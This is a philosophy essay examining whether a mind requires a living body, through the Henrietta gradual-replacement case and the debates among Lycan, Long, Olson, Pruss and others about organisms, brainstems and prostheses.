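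A stronger objection than the one about milliseconds is that the replacement part might itself have to be alive. To respond to its surroundings for decades just as the neuron would have done, it may have to draw energy from the blood, grow new connections and rebuild itself when it wears out. A part that did all this would have a metabolism, and on Long's loose standard it might well be alive. The surgeons would then have replaced living tissue with an unusual kind of living tissue, and the woman's continued conversation would not show that a non-living brain can support a mind. Neither Godfrey-Smith nor Seth goes quite this far. Godfrey-Smith says that a conscious artefact "might not have to be alive", although its hardware would have to be closer to a nervous system than a present-day computer is.

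A functionalist can accept the biology. Mandik requires the chip to match only the causal properties to which other neurons respond, since no experiment could tell a neuron from a chip that shared all of them. A chip could track a neuron's metabolism without having one itself. It contains no harmful oxygen compounds, but it could calculate how much would have built up in the neuron and send a spike when the neuron would have sent one. The neighbouring cells would receive the same spike, although it would no longer protect anything. Nitric oxide is harder to replace because the device must release and detect a real gas, but a reservoir and a great many sensors could do that in principle, and neither is alive.

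This answers the objection for any influence one neuron has on another through signals. It is less convincing for growth and repair, where a part may have to exchange material as well as information with its neighbours, though a functionalist can still ask why only something living could make that exchange. The examples from Godfrey-Smith and Seth show that a matching part would need to be far more complicated than Pylyshyn's chip, but they do not show that it would have to be alive.

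Chalmers can also reply that he claims only that if two systems share an organisation, they share their experiences. If silicon cannot duplicate a neuron, no silicon system has our organisation, and his principle remains true. But it may then not apply to any electronic brain that someone could build. Seth similarly objects that if the laws of nature rule out a perfect replacement, it is hard to learn much about our world by imagining one.

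How damaging this is depends on the claim being tested. Ziff said that "feels tired" cannot, by its meaning, apply to anything that is not alive. A claim about meaning has to hold in impossible cases too, so the woman at stage 3 is a fair test of it even if no surgeon could ever produce her. Searle's claim is about what actually causes minds, so a patient who could not exist under the laws of nature is poor evidence about it.

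Godfrey-Smith thinks his objection removes the pressure to believe that the material is irrelevant, but does not show that biological details matter. A functionalist can add that small differences in processing are ordinary. A cup of coffee or a bad night's sleep probably alters the timing in a brain by more than a millisecond without making people unconscious. If the differences grow until the woman behaves quite unlike her old self, she is no longer the patient in the story, but if they stay small, their existence alone does not explain why her headache should disappear.

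### A living body around the chips

Throughout the series, the surgeons replace only nervous tissue. Chalmers says the changing system remains connected to a body, and the woman's body is still flesh at 100 per cent replacement.

The argument therefore bears most directly on views that require living nervous tissue. Someone who identifies pain with a state of living neurons has to explain what happens to the woman's headache as chips replace her neurons. The options are a sudden loss, a fading that she fails to notice, and Mogensen's borderline region. Anyone who thinks the control centre itself must metabolise faces the same choice, but Searle faces it only if the chips lack the brain's causal powers.

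A philosopher who requires only that the subject be a living thing doesn't have to take a side in this dispute. If the woman is still an organism at stage 3, such a philosopher has no reason to think that her experience faded along the way, and can accept Chalmers's verdict on every case in the series while denying that a robot with the same circuits feels anything. Margaret Boden drew a related distinction in her reply to Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that she held that people, not brains, understand English, and that the brain is the causal basis of intelligence but isn't itself intelligent.

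Chalmers thinks his reasoning extends to systems that differ from us in shape, size and physical make-up, as long as a series of cases with the same organisation connects them to us. To use it against the whole-organism view, he would need a further series from stage 3 to stage 5, in which surgeons replace the woman's heart, gut and skin with devices that send her control centre the same signals as before. She would go on complaining of her headache, and someone who thinks she has one at stage 3 but not at stage 5 would have to say whether it faded as her living organs were replaced. William Lycan's case of Henrietta raises that question, because her surgeons replace more than her nervous system.

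## Henrietta and the living cyborg, 1987 to 2010

The patient, whom William Lycan called Henrietta, is one of three imaginary characters he used to argue that a machine could have experiences. His opponent Douglas Long had more trouble with her than with the other two. Lycan set out his main arguments about Henrietta and an android called Harry in an appendix to his 1987 book *Consciousness*, and returned to them in a 1998 chapter replying to Long. Lycan's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) is an abridged version of that chapter.

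Lycan defends the goose-gander thesis, which says every objection to machine experience applies equally to human experience. Materialists, who think human beings are wholly physical, already find it hard to explain why brain activity should feel like anything. Anyone who thinks machines face a further problem has to find a difference between machines and people that would create it. Lycan suspects most of his opponents are only favouring their own kind, and he calls them chauvinists.

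He uses "machine" to mean an information-processing device that people build in a laboratory or workshop from ordinary materials. It need not be a digital computer. He also assumes that engineers have solved every problem of storing and retrieving information. He admits that this is fairly outrageous, but his opponents can hardly object, since they think a machine would feel nothing however well it processed information.

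### Harry, Hubert and Henrietta

Harry is so lifelike that anyone would take him for an ordinary person. He behaves like a talented American adult of the late twentieth century, and information flows through him much as it does through a human being, although on different hardware. Lycan argues that we judge whether another person is in pain by how she behaves in her circumstances, and that we have the same evidence about Harry because he behaves the same way. Lycan denies that this evidence depends on knowing what is inside. A child who knows no biology can be justified in thinking that her father is in pain, and if we watched a videotape of humanlike creatures from another planet, we would assume without question that they had feelings. Something might override the evidence in Harry's case, but Lycan's opponents have to say what it is.

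A sceptic might object that Harry is an artefact. Lycan tests this objection by imagining Hubert, whose makers synthesise billions of human cells and join them into a molecular duplicate of a human being. Lycan has little doubt that Hubert would have experiences, and if he had none, his early history would probably not be the reason. So an artificial origin should not disqualify Harry either. Lycan adds in a note that discriminating against Harry because of his birthplace would be almost literally racism.

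In Lycan's story, surgeons turn Henrietta, an ordinary human being, into a machine by small steps because a virus is destroying her central nervous system. Afterwards she still has her gift for poetry and describes her sensations as she always did. Lycan imagines a boorish chauvinist who tells her that she is now "cold and dead inside". She protests and describes her inner life to him at length. Lycan then asks which operation is supposed to have ended her experience.

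Pylyshyn and Chalmers used similar stories, but Lycan claims less for his than Chalmers does. He argues that the chauvinist has to find a reason for Henrietta's experience to end, and that this is harder than it looks. He does not try to prove that her experience survives, and he allows that it might end somewhere and that the point at which it ends might be vague.

In Lycan's version the surgeons also replace, "if you like, much of the rest of Henrietta". He can leave this to the reader because he doesn't think it matters, though Long came to see it as decisive.

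Lycan also considers Ziff's reason, that a robot is not a living organism. He asks what being alive requires. If being alive means moving by oneself, growing and regulating one's own functions, or reproducing, a machine could do it and would then be alive in the relevant sense. If it means metabolizing or being made of protein, a machine very likely could not qualify, but Lycan doesn't see what either has to do with experience.

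He then asks whether Henrietta died during the operations. If she was alive and no longer is, somebody should hold a funeral for her. But the mourners would first have to persuade her that she was dead, and they could then discuss the arrangements with her.

The joke works only if we assume that Henrietta is choosing the hymns. An opponent could reply that Henrietta has died and that a machine with her memories is choosing them, which is macabre but not contradictory.

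### Needs of one's own

In his reply, Long first doubts that Harry's behaviour is the same as ours in the sense that Lycan's argument requires. An actor can weep and clutch his head without being sad, because he means to reproduce only the behaviour. A robot could do this too, and Long thinks of Harry as an amazing puppet with electronic strings.

In *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, he contrasts this with "animate behaviour", the behaviour of living human beings and animals that arises from their own needs, interests and concerns. It is mostly voluntary and purposive. It can include reflexes, as when someone winces and pulls back from a hot utensil, but not tics and spasms. We understand what an animal does because we know that food, water and mates attract it and that injury and hunger threaten it. A robot on an assembly line may "try" again and again to weld a joint that is out of position,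 but only the people who run the line could be frustrated. A Mars probe can work out the best way to find features of the planet that interest its makers, but Long denies that it could reason for purposes that arise from its own nature.

Long draws here on Jay Rosenberg, a colleague who believed that rational machines were possible and thought it bigotry to dismiss them because of what they were made of. Rosenberg had discussed ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words from a client's statements and turning them into questions. His objection was that ELIZA does not and cannot care, because a computer does not "(yet)" have needs, goals or interests. He thought that engineers would have to make a computer self-interested for it to be truly intelligent.

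Long accepts that Harry's builders could make him scream and run from a pit bull but stand still while a technician takes him apart for cleaning. Harry would then treat the two cases differently, but Long does not see what would make him care which one happened.

The idea of animate behaviour may look circular. David Armstrong, who explained mental states as states apt to cause certain behaviour, counted only physical movements as behaviour, because an account that relied on behaviour already involving a mind would presuppose what it was meant to explain. Long answers that we can find out empirically whether something is a living organism. That is true, but it settles only part of the question, because an oak is also a living organism. To tell that a movement comes from a want, we need to know more than that the thing that moved is alive.

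Long also expects to be accused of dualism, as if he were saying that Harry has the outer half of human behaviour but lacks the inner half. He replies that Harry is the wrong kind of subject, not that he lacks something inner. Harry's case is much like that of a man who is not a judge and so cannot sentence anyone, however exactly he copies a judge's words.

Lycan had already published two objections in 1998, and Long reports both. The first is that a purpose is a purpose whether it comes from nature or from an engineer. Lycan thinks that a state must have the right function to be mental, but that a designer can give it that function as well as evolution can. The second is that Harry's activities will depend less on his original program as he learns, and that chance defects, bugs and randomising devices will give him quirks that nobody could predict from that program alone.

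Long has a good answer about the quirks, which is that old computers become unpredictable too and we don't respect them more for it. He also says that we have to ask whose purposes Harry has, and that they ultimately belong to Harry's designers.

Hubert makes this answer less convincing. Long accepts that Hubert could have a mind, and says that robots are ruled out for a reason other than being artificial. Even if someone had designed Hubert's genes, his motives would be his own as long as they developed by the same biological principles as other people's. Long objects only to the phrase about sticking cells together, because the cells have to form a growing, functioning organism and not a heap of tiny building blocks.

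But suppose Hubert's makers wanted a docile servant and chose his genes accordingly. On Long's account, his docility would still be his own, even though he has it because it serves his makers' purposes. So if Harry's motives are not his own, this must be because he has no needs from which they could grow, and the argument about engineers adds little. Long does not attribute this objection to Lycan. It helps Henrietta's case, because engineers made her whole nervous system.

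### From brain death to the living cyborg

Long (1994), in *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel*, argued that inanimate mechanisms cannot act with genuine purpose and differ in kind from human beings and animals. He answered Lycan's question about the *n*th operation by drawing the line at brain death. On his view, Henrietta could no longer have sensations or beliefs once the surgeons had replaced so much of her cortex that she counted as brain dead. This puts the end of her mind at about stage 2.

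Drawing the line at brain death is not arbitrary, since doctors use brain death for reasons that have nothing to do with robots. But those reasons don't apply to Henrietta. An ordinary brain-dead patient does not talk and cannot breathe without a ventilator. Henrietta talks and breathes, and the electronics in her skull control both.

By 2010 Long had changed his mind. In *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, he says that the death of Henrietta's brain might conceivably not be her death, because in the story artificial circuits maintain her mental functions and those of her heart and lungs. If the surgeons stopped at stage 3, she would be a cyborg. As long as such a cyborg is a living organism, she is "technically" no counterexample to the thesis that life is necessary for mind. The needs, interests and concerns that justify us in ascribing mental states to her would be "carried over" from when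 she was fully biological. Henrietta was meant to refute the thesis, but Long says in a note that Lycan, his functionalist opponent, privately suggested this way of keeping it.

Long does not extend this to the android at stage 5. It might keep voicing "outdated information" about Henrietta's motives and feelings, but those motives would no longer explain its behavior. It could have no genuine interest in food, water, air, relatives, friends, injury or death. Long thinks the boorish chauvinist might well be right about her at that point.

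Long leaves two ways of talking about such a machine as if it had a mind. People who had lived with androids for years might enlarge their concept of a mind to include them. Or they might speak of an android's pain in a secondary sense, as children speak of a doll's. Long says that if we call a doll's state pain, it is appropriate to pretend to give the doll aspirin, but not to give it real aspirin. On this view, a friend who brought Henrietta a real aspirin at stage 5 would be making a mistake, even if she had asked for it.

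Long's wording is cautious, but he conceded a great deal. On his 1994 view, Henrietta lost her mind when she lost her living cortex. On his 2010 view, she could lose every neuron in her brain and spinal cord and keep her mind, provided that she still counted as an organism. If she does, Long and Lycan agree about every operation on her nervous system and disagree only once the surgeons start on her heart, gut and skin. The 2010 view also means that she need not die at stage 3, but if she dies between stage 3 and stage 5, a machine that calls itself Henrietta will remain.

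### The online discussion of 2009

The National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) records the discussion that followed when Lycan's abridged paper appeared on the Center's website. In his comment, Long gave the reply about the cyborg more tentatively, writing that Henrietta "perhaps" could still count as a living organism and that her needs "might be" carried over.

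William Robinson's objection had the most effect on Lycan's view of Henrietta. Robinson thinks that certain activity in groups of neurons, which researchers have not yet identified, causes experience, but he doesn't think that a mind needs living tissue. If the same activity occurs in Henrietta's new parts, she still has experiences. If the parts produce the same behaviour in some other way, she has none, "no matter what she says". Lycan doesn't specify which kind of parts the surgeons used.

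In his reply of 6 November, Lycan agreed with Robinson and others that the Henrietta example "does not settle anything". He conceded less than the quotation suggests, because he had used her only to put the burden of proof on his opponents. But her protests were supposed to make the chauvinist's position look absurd, and if parts of Robinson's other kind are possible, she would protest in the same words without experiencing anything. His argument would be stronger if it added, as at stage 3, that the signals inside her nervous system stay the same. But parts that exchange the right signals might still lack the activity that causes experience.

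Cara Spencer offered another reason to treat people and machines differently. She knows that she has experiences and can see that other people are like her, which gives her evidence about them that she doesn't have about a machine. Lycan conceded that knowing someone is made of the same material would strengthen the case. Henrietta at stage 3 has all the parts of us that a neighbour could see, but differs in the part that Robinson thinks matters most.

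A commentator who had worked with the physicist Roger Penrose objected that consciousness depends on neurons that electrical junctions have fused into synchronised groups, so replacing Henrietta's neurons one by one would destroy what made her conscious. Pentti Haikonen complained that Harry is as unreal as Homer Simpson and so has no experiences. Lycan answered that his opponents had claimed that no machine could have experiences, however closely it resembled a person, and that he needed only a coherent imaginary case to refute a claim about what is conceivable. He allowed that scientists might discover a reason why nobody could build a sentient being from inorganic parts.

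Two comments help Long, perhaps more than the commentators intended. Bénédicte Veillet, who sided with Lycan, noticed that we would probably still think an alien had feelings if we learned that its brain was very different from ours, but that we waver when we learn what is inside Harry. She suggested that our concept of experience may be connected with our concept of life. Bernhard Nickel thought that Henrietta's story might lead us to count some artificial creatures as human, which would leave open whether machines, as opposed to humans, could feel anything. Lycan agreed that we could reasonably consider Henrietta still human despite her prosthetic brain. But if she is still human at stage 3, she is a poor example of a machine with experiences, and Lycan needs the android at stage 5 to make his point.

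Lycan called his disagreement with Long a stalemate. He believed that Harry's internal states were genuinely psychological and was not convinced that such states require life, but he had no "compelling argument" against Long's view.

### Needs of the present and needs carried over

Nobody in the 2009 discussion asked Long how needs can be carried over from one body to another. Neither Lycan nor the commentators raised the objections below in that discussion.

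At stage 3 Henrietta needs water because her living cells are losing it. Her kidneys and skin would need water today whatever had happened to her last year, so she did not carry this need over from anywhere. The surgeons did carry over what her brain had developed from such needs, including her habit of putting the kettle on when she is thirsty, her fear of dogs and her affection for her brother.

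Henrietta's past cannot be enough to give her a mind, because the android at stage 5 has the same past and Long says it has no mind. So her mind must depend at least partly on her present living body. It is less clear whether Long thinks her past is also necessary. If Hubert's makers assembled him as an adult, he would have no childhood, yet Long seems willing to treat him like any other organism as long as his cells work together as one.

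Relying on present needs gives a sensible result for thirst and hunger. Once the surgeons have replaced Henrietta's gut and every other living part, she has no use for food, and if she says that she is starving, her information is in a plain sense out of date. But she may still feel hunger. People who have lost a foot sometimes feel pain in it, and this is still pain even though it gives them false information about the foot. Long could reply that an amputee is still a living creature and the android is not, but then his argument would no longer depend on her information being out of date.

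Friendship is harder for Long to explain. Suppose Henrietta's brother visits her every Sunday. Replacing her liver does not make her affection for him out of date, because he is still alive and she still remembers growing up with him. Long puts relatives and friends on the same list as food and air, and gives no separate reason why an android could not care about them. He might say that only creatures who begin life needing care come to love anyone. This could explain how her affection began, but not why it would end when the surgeons replaced her liver.

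### An organic body that never had a brain

The case of an organic body built with an electronic controller tests these two readings of Long. Suppose the controller is a copy of Henrietta's. When the body's cells run short of water, the electronics register this and its hand reaches for a glass. The body is as thirsty as Henrietta if a mind depends on present needs. But if a mind depends on needs carried over from an earlier life, the body feels no thirst, because it had no earlier life of its own, even though no examination could distinguish it from Henrietta. Long does not discuss this body, but what he says about Hubert favours the view that it is thirsty.

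That view has an odd consequence for Harry. Engineers could take the electronics out of his android body, connect them to an organic body that had grown without a brain, and adapt them to run its heart and lungs. Harry would then control a body that has needs. If a living body was all he lacked, the engineers would have given him a mind by giving him a liver and other organs.

Long could accept this, or say that Harry's motives still belong to his designers, although Hubert's case makes that hard to defend. A better answer would be that Harry does not have a mind yet. Long insists that a living creature's motives *develop* from its needs, and on the day of the operation Harry's have not developed that way. His talk of being hungry comes from a program written before he had a stomach. After some years of feeding and protecting his new body, he might have motives that developed from its needs.

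This would also explain why Long mentions Henrietta's past. Her electronics have not had time to learn anything from her body, but they copy a brain that learned from it for decades. On this reading, a mind requires a living body now and motives that grew out of a living body's needs. Henrietta at stage 3 has both. The android at stage 5 has only the motives, and Harry on the day of his operation has only the living body. The organic body with the copied controller has motives that grew in someone else's life, and it is hard to say whether those should count. Long does not state these two requirements, but together they fit what he says about Henrietta and the android better than either does alone.

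### Whether artificial organs could have needs

At stage 4 most of Henrietta's organs are artificial, and her heart runs on electricity. She will die if its battery runs down, so its smooth running is her concern, whereas Long says that Harry's smooth running is our concern and not his. Henrietta needs electricity just as she once needed a healthy heart muscle, and some people with pacemakers need it in the same way. An artificial organ can therefore give its owner needs, as long as she is alive.

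By the end of stage 4, she may have as many needs as ever, though more of them are for power and spare parts. After the surgeons remove her last living tissue, the android still requires electricity and repairs, and fire would still destroy it. On Long's view, though, it no longer has needs of its own.

He would probably compare them to a car's need for oil, since the car needs oil to keep going but only the driver minds if it stops. The comparison works fairly well for Harry, whose makers built him for their own purposes, but not for the android that Henrietta becomes, because her surgeons were treating a patient, not building something useful. If the android's need for electricity is not its own, then the need doesn't belong to anyone else either, except in the sense that her brother would be sorry to lose her.

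To argue that a thing without life has nothing to lose, Long would need to identify something that living bodies do and the android does not, and that explains why things matter to living bodies. Otherwise he would only be repeating the claim that a mind requires life. Metabolism is an obvious candidate, but Lycan had already asked what metabolism has to do with experience, and Long's appeal to natural needs does not answer that question.

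### A body that has a mind, or a body that houses one

The electronics in Henrietta's skull can be in exactly the same states at stage 3 and stage 5. Long holds that mental states belong to Henrietta and not to her control centre, just as an ordinary woman has a headache and her brain does not. He would therefore reject how the question is framed if someone asked whether her living body makes the electronic states mental or merely houses the device that has them.

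This is a reasonable reply, but it makes her headache depend on organs that seem to have nothing to do with it. Suppose the surgeons replace her last living organ while she is complaining of a headache. The electronics receive the same signals as before, and she doesn't pause in her sentence. If she was still a living creature until that moment, Long has to say that the headache stopped then. If she had already ceased to be one, Long has to say that it stopped or faded earlier without her noticing. This raises the same puzzle as Chalmers's case of the woman at the basketball game, with organs in place of neurons.

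A judge who retires at midnight loses the power to sentence people without any change in his brain. Nobody finds this mysterious, because the power depends on his position and not on his inner states. If pain also depended on what kind of thing someone was, Henrietta could lose it in the same way. This is perhaps believable for some mental states. Whether a man intends to marry, for example, may depend partly on whether he lives somewhere that has marriage, but it is much harder to believe that anyone could lose a headache in this way.

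A computer-controlled greenhouse raises the opposite difficulty. The computer measures soil moisture, waters the plants when they need it, and opens the vents when they are too hot. The plants are alive and have needs, and the computer responds to those needs, but nobody thinks the greenhouse feels thirsty. Unlike the greenhouse, Henrietta talks and has a past, but a talking greenhouse that ran on a copy of her electronics would not be a much more convincing example of a mind. Long has to explain why an electronic control centre in a living body is different.

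He can say that the greenhouse contains many organisms and a gardener's tool, whereas Henrietta is one organism and her control centre is part of her. This seems the right kind of answer, but it depends on details that Lycan's story leaves out. If the electronics run on a battery, they could keep working for some time after her body died. If they draw their energy from her blood, they stop when she starves, and it is easier to see them as one of her organs. Long says only that Henrietta does not violate his thesis *if* she counts as a living organism, and he gives no argument that she counts as one.

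## Whether she is still an organism, 1990 to 2021

Long's reply to Lycan works only if Henrietta is still a living organism at stage 3. Since 1990, philosophers of personal identity have worked on a closely related problem. Those who think each of us is an animal have had to say how much of an animal surgeons could replace before no animal was left. These philosophers have focused more on survival than on minds, but their claims about organisms apply to Henrietta.

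### An organism and its life

In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen argued that particles make up a larger thing only when their joint activity amounts to a life. On this view there are cats and people but, strictly speaking, no chairs. Eric Olson's *The Human Animal* (1997) is less firm in rejecting chairs but also explains organisms by their lives. As Belshaw reports in *Animals, Identity and Persistence* (2011), Olson compares a living thing to a fountain, because matter constantly flows through it while its form stays much the same. A corpse or a statue keeps its form because its materials are stable, whereas an animal must repair damage, remove waste, fight infection and digest food to keep its form.

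In *Replies*, Olson (2008) points out that a human being starts as a microscopic embryo shaped like a frisbee, grows by a factor of several trillion, and can survive losing its arms and legs. A statue could not survive similar changes. Olson thinks an organism survives them because its life continues, and he concludes that it exists for exactly as long as that life does.

We have to ask whether the life that began with Henrietta's embryo is still going on at stage 3, and which things take part in it. Her liver clearly does, but her control centre doesn't seem to, since a circuit keeps its form without any work by her body.

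Constant rebuilding cannot be the whole test, though, because most people would call tooth enamel part of a person even though it contains no living cells and the body cannot regrow it. Perhaps enamel counts because her body made it, and a transplanted heart would count because her body would feed and repair it. Her body did not make the control centre, so whether the centre is part of her depends largely on whether her body feeds and repairs it.

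### Part of her, or attached to her

Olson (2003) holds in *An Argument for Animalism* that no animal could be even partly inorganic. If surgeons replace an animal's leg with a metal one, the animal gets smaller and has something inorganic attached to it. On this view, Henrietta has been getting smaller since her first operation. Olson's test is whether a part is "caught up" in the animal's metabolism, not whether it is metal, and he told Belshaw that someone could in principle build an organism from metal parts.

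In *Animalism and Brains*, Pruss (2007) gives three arguments for a similar conclusion. He defines a prosthesis as a mechanical device that does some or all of a body part's work but that the body does not maintain or nourish in the usual way. He first argues that a contact lens does some of the eye's focusing but is plainly not part of the body, and that other prostheses do not seem relevantly different.

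In the second, doctors replace the heart of a patient called Jones with a roomful of machinery. Jones has not grown to fill the room, and a technician who changes a valve is not operating on her. Since the size of a device should not matter, a pump that fits inside her chest is not part of her either. Pruss then imagines that a motor fails and a doctor turns the shaft by hand. The doctor now does the motor's job but has not become part of Jones.

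His third argument is that someone else can own or lease out a person's prosthesis, but nobody can own another person's body parts. If a bankrupt man turned his fortune into an artificial leg of gold and diamonds, a court could reasonably order him to sell it and buy a wooden one.

The argument about the room is the most persuasive of the three. The argument about property is weak when applied to vital devices. No court would order the sale of an artificial heart that was keeping its owner alive, yet Pruss denies that such a heart is part of her. Whether a court would let creditors take something seems to depend on how badly the owner needs it.

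By Pruss's definition, a device that the body comes to feed and maintain is no longer a prosthesis, but he does not say whether it is then part of the person. On his view, Henrietta's control centre is not part of her if it runs on a battery that technicians replace. If it draws its energy from her blood and her cells repair it, his arguments do not settle whether it is part of her.

Belshaw points out that someone with a pacemaker is a living animal whether or not the pacemaker is part of that animal. Henrietta could likewise be a living organism that does not include the electronics. Olson denies this because of what the brainstem does.

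### The brainstem

The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It drives breathing and helps to control the heartbeat and blood pressure. Olson illustrates its importance with two imaginary men, Tim and Tom. If surgeons attach Tim's arm to Tom, the result is Tom with a new arm. If they attach Tim's head to Tom's headless body, Olson says the result is Tim, because the head contains the equipment that directs the body's vital functions. His answer doesn't depend on Tim's memories, since he would say the same if both men were in a persistent vegetative state.

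Olson then considers Tom's headless body connected to an artificial brainstem. However well it works, he denies that it is a living organism. His argument, applied to Henrietta, is roughly this:

1. A living organism must be able to coordinate its own vital functions.
2. No machine is part of an organism.
3. At stage 3, a machine coordinates the vital functions of Henrietta's body.
4. So her body does not coordinate them itself, and it is not a living organism.

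On this view she is still an organism at stage 2, because she has lost most of her cortex but not her brainstem. The organism ends when the surgeons replace the brainstem, even if they do it gradually.

Suppose the surgeons replace a woman's brainstem first and then stop. Her cortex is alive and working, and she reads the newspaper and complains about the food. On Olson's 1997 view, there is no longer a living organism there, so if only living organisms have sensations, she feels nothing, which is unbelievable. Olson avoids this result because he does not hold the life-is-necessary thesis, but Long could not adopt Olson's view of the brainstem without accepting that she feels nothing.

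Belshaw raises several objections to the brainstem view, including one to Olson's claim that even a perfect duplicate brainstem would not save the original animal. Olson had argued that removing the old brainstem would cause perhaps a thousandth of a second of "metabolic anarchy", and that the animal's life would end in that gap. Belshaw answers that the surgeons could avoid the gap by connecting the patient to a large brainstem machine before removing anything. Henrietta's surgery is gradual, so it need not leave a gap either.

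That leaves the claim that a body with an inorganic brainstem cannot be an animal. Belshaw grants that the device is not part of the animal, but he denies that this shows there is no animal. He accepts that an organism is a regulated system and not just a collection of parts. Olson needs the stronger claim that an organism must regulate itself from within. Belshaw thinks this claim sounds plausible only because we picture a patient whom machines keep going rather badly, and that it loses its appeal when the replacement works perfectly and the patient looks and talks as he always did.

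Belshaw also imagines surgeons connecting a living brainstem from the patient's twin alongside the original and then removing the original. If the identity of the brainstem determines the identity of the animal, the operation replaces the patient with his twin, even though it changes nothing about the patient's breathing, thoughts or appearance. This seems a good reason to reject that version of the brainstem view. Someone could still insist that an animal needs a living brainstem, even if it needn't be the original, and Henrietta at stage 3 has none.

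Pruss offers better support for the first premise. He argues that if one part of an organism controls another, losing the controlling part threatens the organism more than losing the controlled part. If someone replaces an octopus's arms with mechanical ones, we still seem to have the same octopus. If someone replaces the central portion instead, only a machine connects the arms. Pruss also describes a motorised leg built around the bones of the patient's own severed leg, where the bones move but are only material in a device. On this view, Henrietta's flesh at stage 3 has become something like a prosthesis for her control centre.

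Pruss connects control with striving. A fish out of water is alive as long as it struggles for oxygen, even though it gets none. If a brainstem keeps sending signals to a missing heart, the animal is still striving to circulate its blood. But a heart that beats in a dish because someone stimulates it is not striving on an animal's behalf.

The bones in the motorised leg are a poor model for Henrietta's organs. The bones do nothing unless the motor moves them, whereas her liver and white blood cells do a great deal without central control. Pruss also accepts that an early embryo, whose brain controls very little, might survive the destruction of that brain. Olson too counts an embryo as an organism. So a human organism can exist without a central controller, at least at first. Someone who thinks the brainstem is essential could reply that the brain later takes over the body's regulation, and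 that the body can't then regulate itself without it. Whether an adult body can do so is partly an empirical question, and brain-dead patients provide some evidence.

### Living bodies without working brains

The neurologist Alan Shewmon argued from brain-death cases that a body can remain an integrated organism without a working brain. The patients need a ventilator and intensive care, but with this help, as Belshaw notes, a brain-dead body may digest food, fight infection or support a developing foetus. Organs kept alive in separate tanks could not do these things. Pregnancy, for example, requires the heart, kidneys, hormones and womb to respond to each other throughout.

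The usual reply is that the machines and the nurses now do the integrating, leaving a set of living organs with outside support. Pruss would add that a body with a destroyed brain no longer strives for the functions that distinguish a human being. But a ventilator only moves air. It does not control how the stomach digests food or which bacteria the immune system attacks, and plenty of conscious patients need one. The reply is stronger where staff have to replace missing hormones and control the patient's temperature, since the brain would otherwise regulate both. Even so, the cases make it hard to maintain that only the brain turns a collection of organs into an organism.

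If Shewmon is right, Henrietta is an organism at stage 3. Her doctors could switch off the electronic control centre and put her on a ventilator. Her body would then be in much the same condition as a brain-dead patient's, which Shewmon counts as a living organism. Switching the control centre back on would not kill it, so whether she is an organism would not depend on what is in her skull.

This gives Long the organism he needs, but nobody thinks that a brain-dead body feels anything, which is partly why Long once put the end of Henrietta's mind at brain death. If her body is the same living organism whether the control centre is on or off, then being an organism does no more to produce thought in her than it does in an oak, which doesn't think. Long can still say that being an organism is necessary for thought, but it is harder to see what the living body adds to the electronics.

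These philosophers divide the opposite way over a living brain in an artificial body. David Hershenov's *Animals, Persons and Bioethics* lists Olson, van Inwagen and Shewmon among those who think a human animal could survive as just a brain. Pruss agrees, because the brain is the controlling part and, he argues, functions in a more complex way than the rest of the body put together. Belshaw thinks a detached living brain is no more an organism than a detached kidney, though he suspects it might still be the person.

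On Pruss's view, the dancer in C. L. Moore's story is a living animal the size of a brain, and Henrietta at stage 3 is probably not an animal. On Belshaw's view, Henrietta is an animal and the dancer isn't. Long would presumably want to say that both can think, but if only organisms have minds, he can't say that on either view. He could say that a living brain is enough of a living thing to satisfy his thesis, or he could follow Shewmon, who on Hershenov's account accepts that an animal can be the size of a brain and that a body without a brain can also be an animal.

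### Thinking with something that is not part of her

If Henrietta's body is a living organism and her control centre is only attached to it, then the device that produces her complaints and her wish for an aspirin is not part of the organism that Long says has the headache. People also see through contact lenses that are not part of them, but their living eyes and brains do the seeing, whereas no part of Henrietta's organism does the thinking.

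Gové's *Distributed Cognition, Neuroprostheses and their Implications to Non-Physicalist Theories of Mind* discusses a similar puzzle about Otto, a character invented by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of addresses that other people would remember. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook functions as memory and so belongs to his mind. Olson objects that even if the notebook became part of Otto, it would never become part of any organism, so Otto would not be an organism. The same reasoning applies to Henrietta if Olson is right about machines. If the control centre is part of her but not part of the organism, she is not the organism, and Long's living subject is someone or something else.

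Gové looks for an answer in hylomorphism, Aristotle's view that a living thing is matter organised by a form. The soul is the form of a living body and gives it its powers, which in human beings include thought. For a hylomorphist, whether an inorganic part can belong to a thinking subject depends on whether a soul can organise that part. Aristotle remarked that if every circle anyone had seen were bronze, bronze would still be no part of what makes something a circle. Similarly, flesh might be no part of what makes something a human being.

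Gové reports that in 2008 Hershenov considered two views of what happens to a person's soul when machinery replaces most of her body. It may come to organise only the organic part of the brain that remains, or it may organise the machinery too. The second view is supported by the fact that she moves the machinery by thinking, just as she used to move her arms. But the inorganic parts don't grow or decay, and don't depend on each other for survival as living organs do, which favours the first view. Hershenov expected that readers might prefer the first. At stage 3 Henrietta's brain has no organic part left, so on that view her soul has nothing in her head to organise.

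Gové proposes separating thinking in the broad sense, which devices can take part in, from the soul, which extends only as far as a single life does. A device counts as taking part in someone's thinking because it serves a living organism that has the capacity for mind. This works well for Otto, who still has a brain that reads the notebook. Henrietta's body is alive, but it is less clear what its own capacity for mind consists in once the electronics do all the processing. She passes Gové's test if that capacity can depend on the electronics, but she fails it, as a brain-dead body would, if the capacity has to be there before anyone attaches a device.

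### Becoming a machine

Lynne Rudder Baker thought that a person could survive losing all her flesh. In her view, a body constitutes a person in roughly the way a block of marble constitutes a statue. The two are in the same place but are not identical, because the body could exist without the capacity to think of itself as "I" and the person could not. According to Olson, Baker claimed that if artificial gadgets gradually replaced all her parts and the resulting machine had mental properties just like hers, she would be that machine. She called Olson's denial of this "totally ad hoc".

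Olson answers that he has good reason to believe that Baker is a biological organism and that a biological organism cannot become an inorganic machine. It follows that Baker cannot become one. She accepts the second claim but not the conclusion, so she has to reject the first, and Olson thinks it misleading of her to keep saying that she is an animal.

Olson supports the first claim with an argument about thinking animals. There is a human animal sitting in your chair, it is thinking, and you are the only thinking being in your chair, so you are that animal. The argument is valid, but it does not easily apply to Henrietta at stage 3. If her control centre is not part of any animal, it is doubtful that the animal in her chair is thinking.

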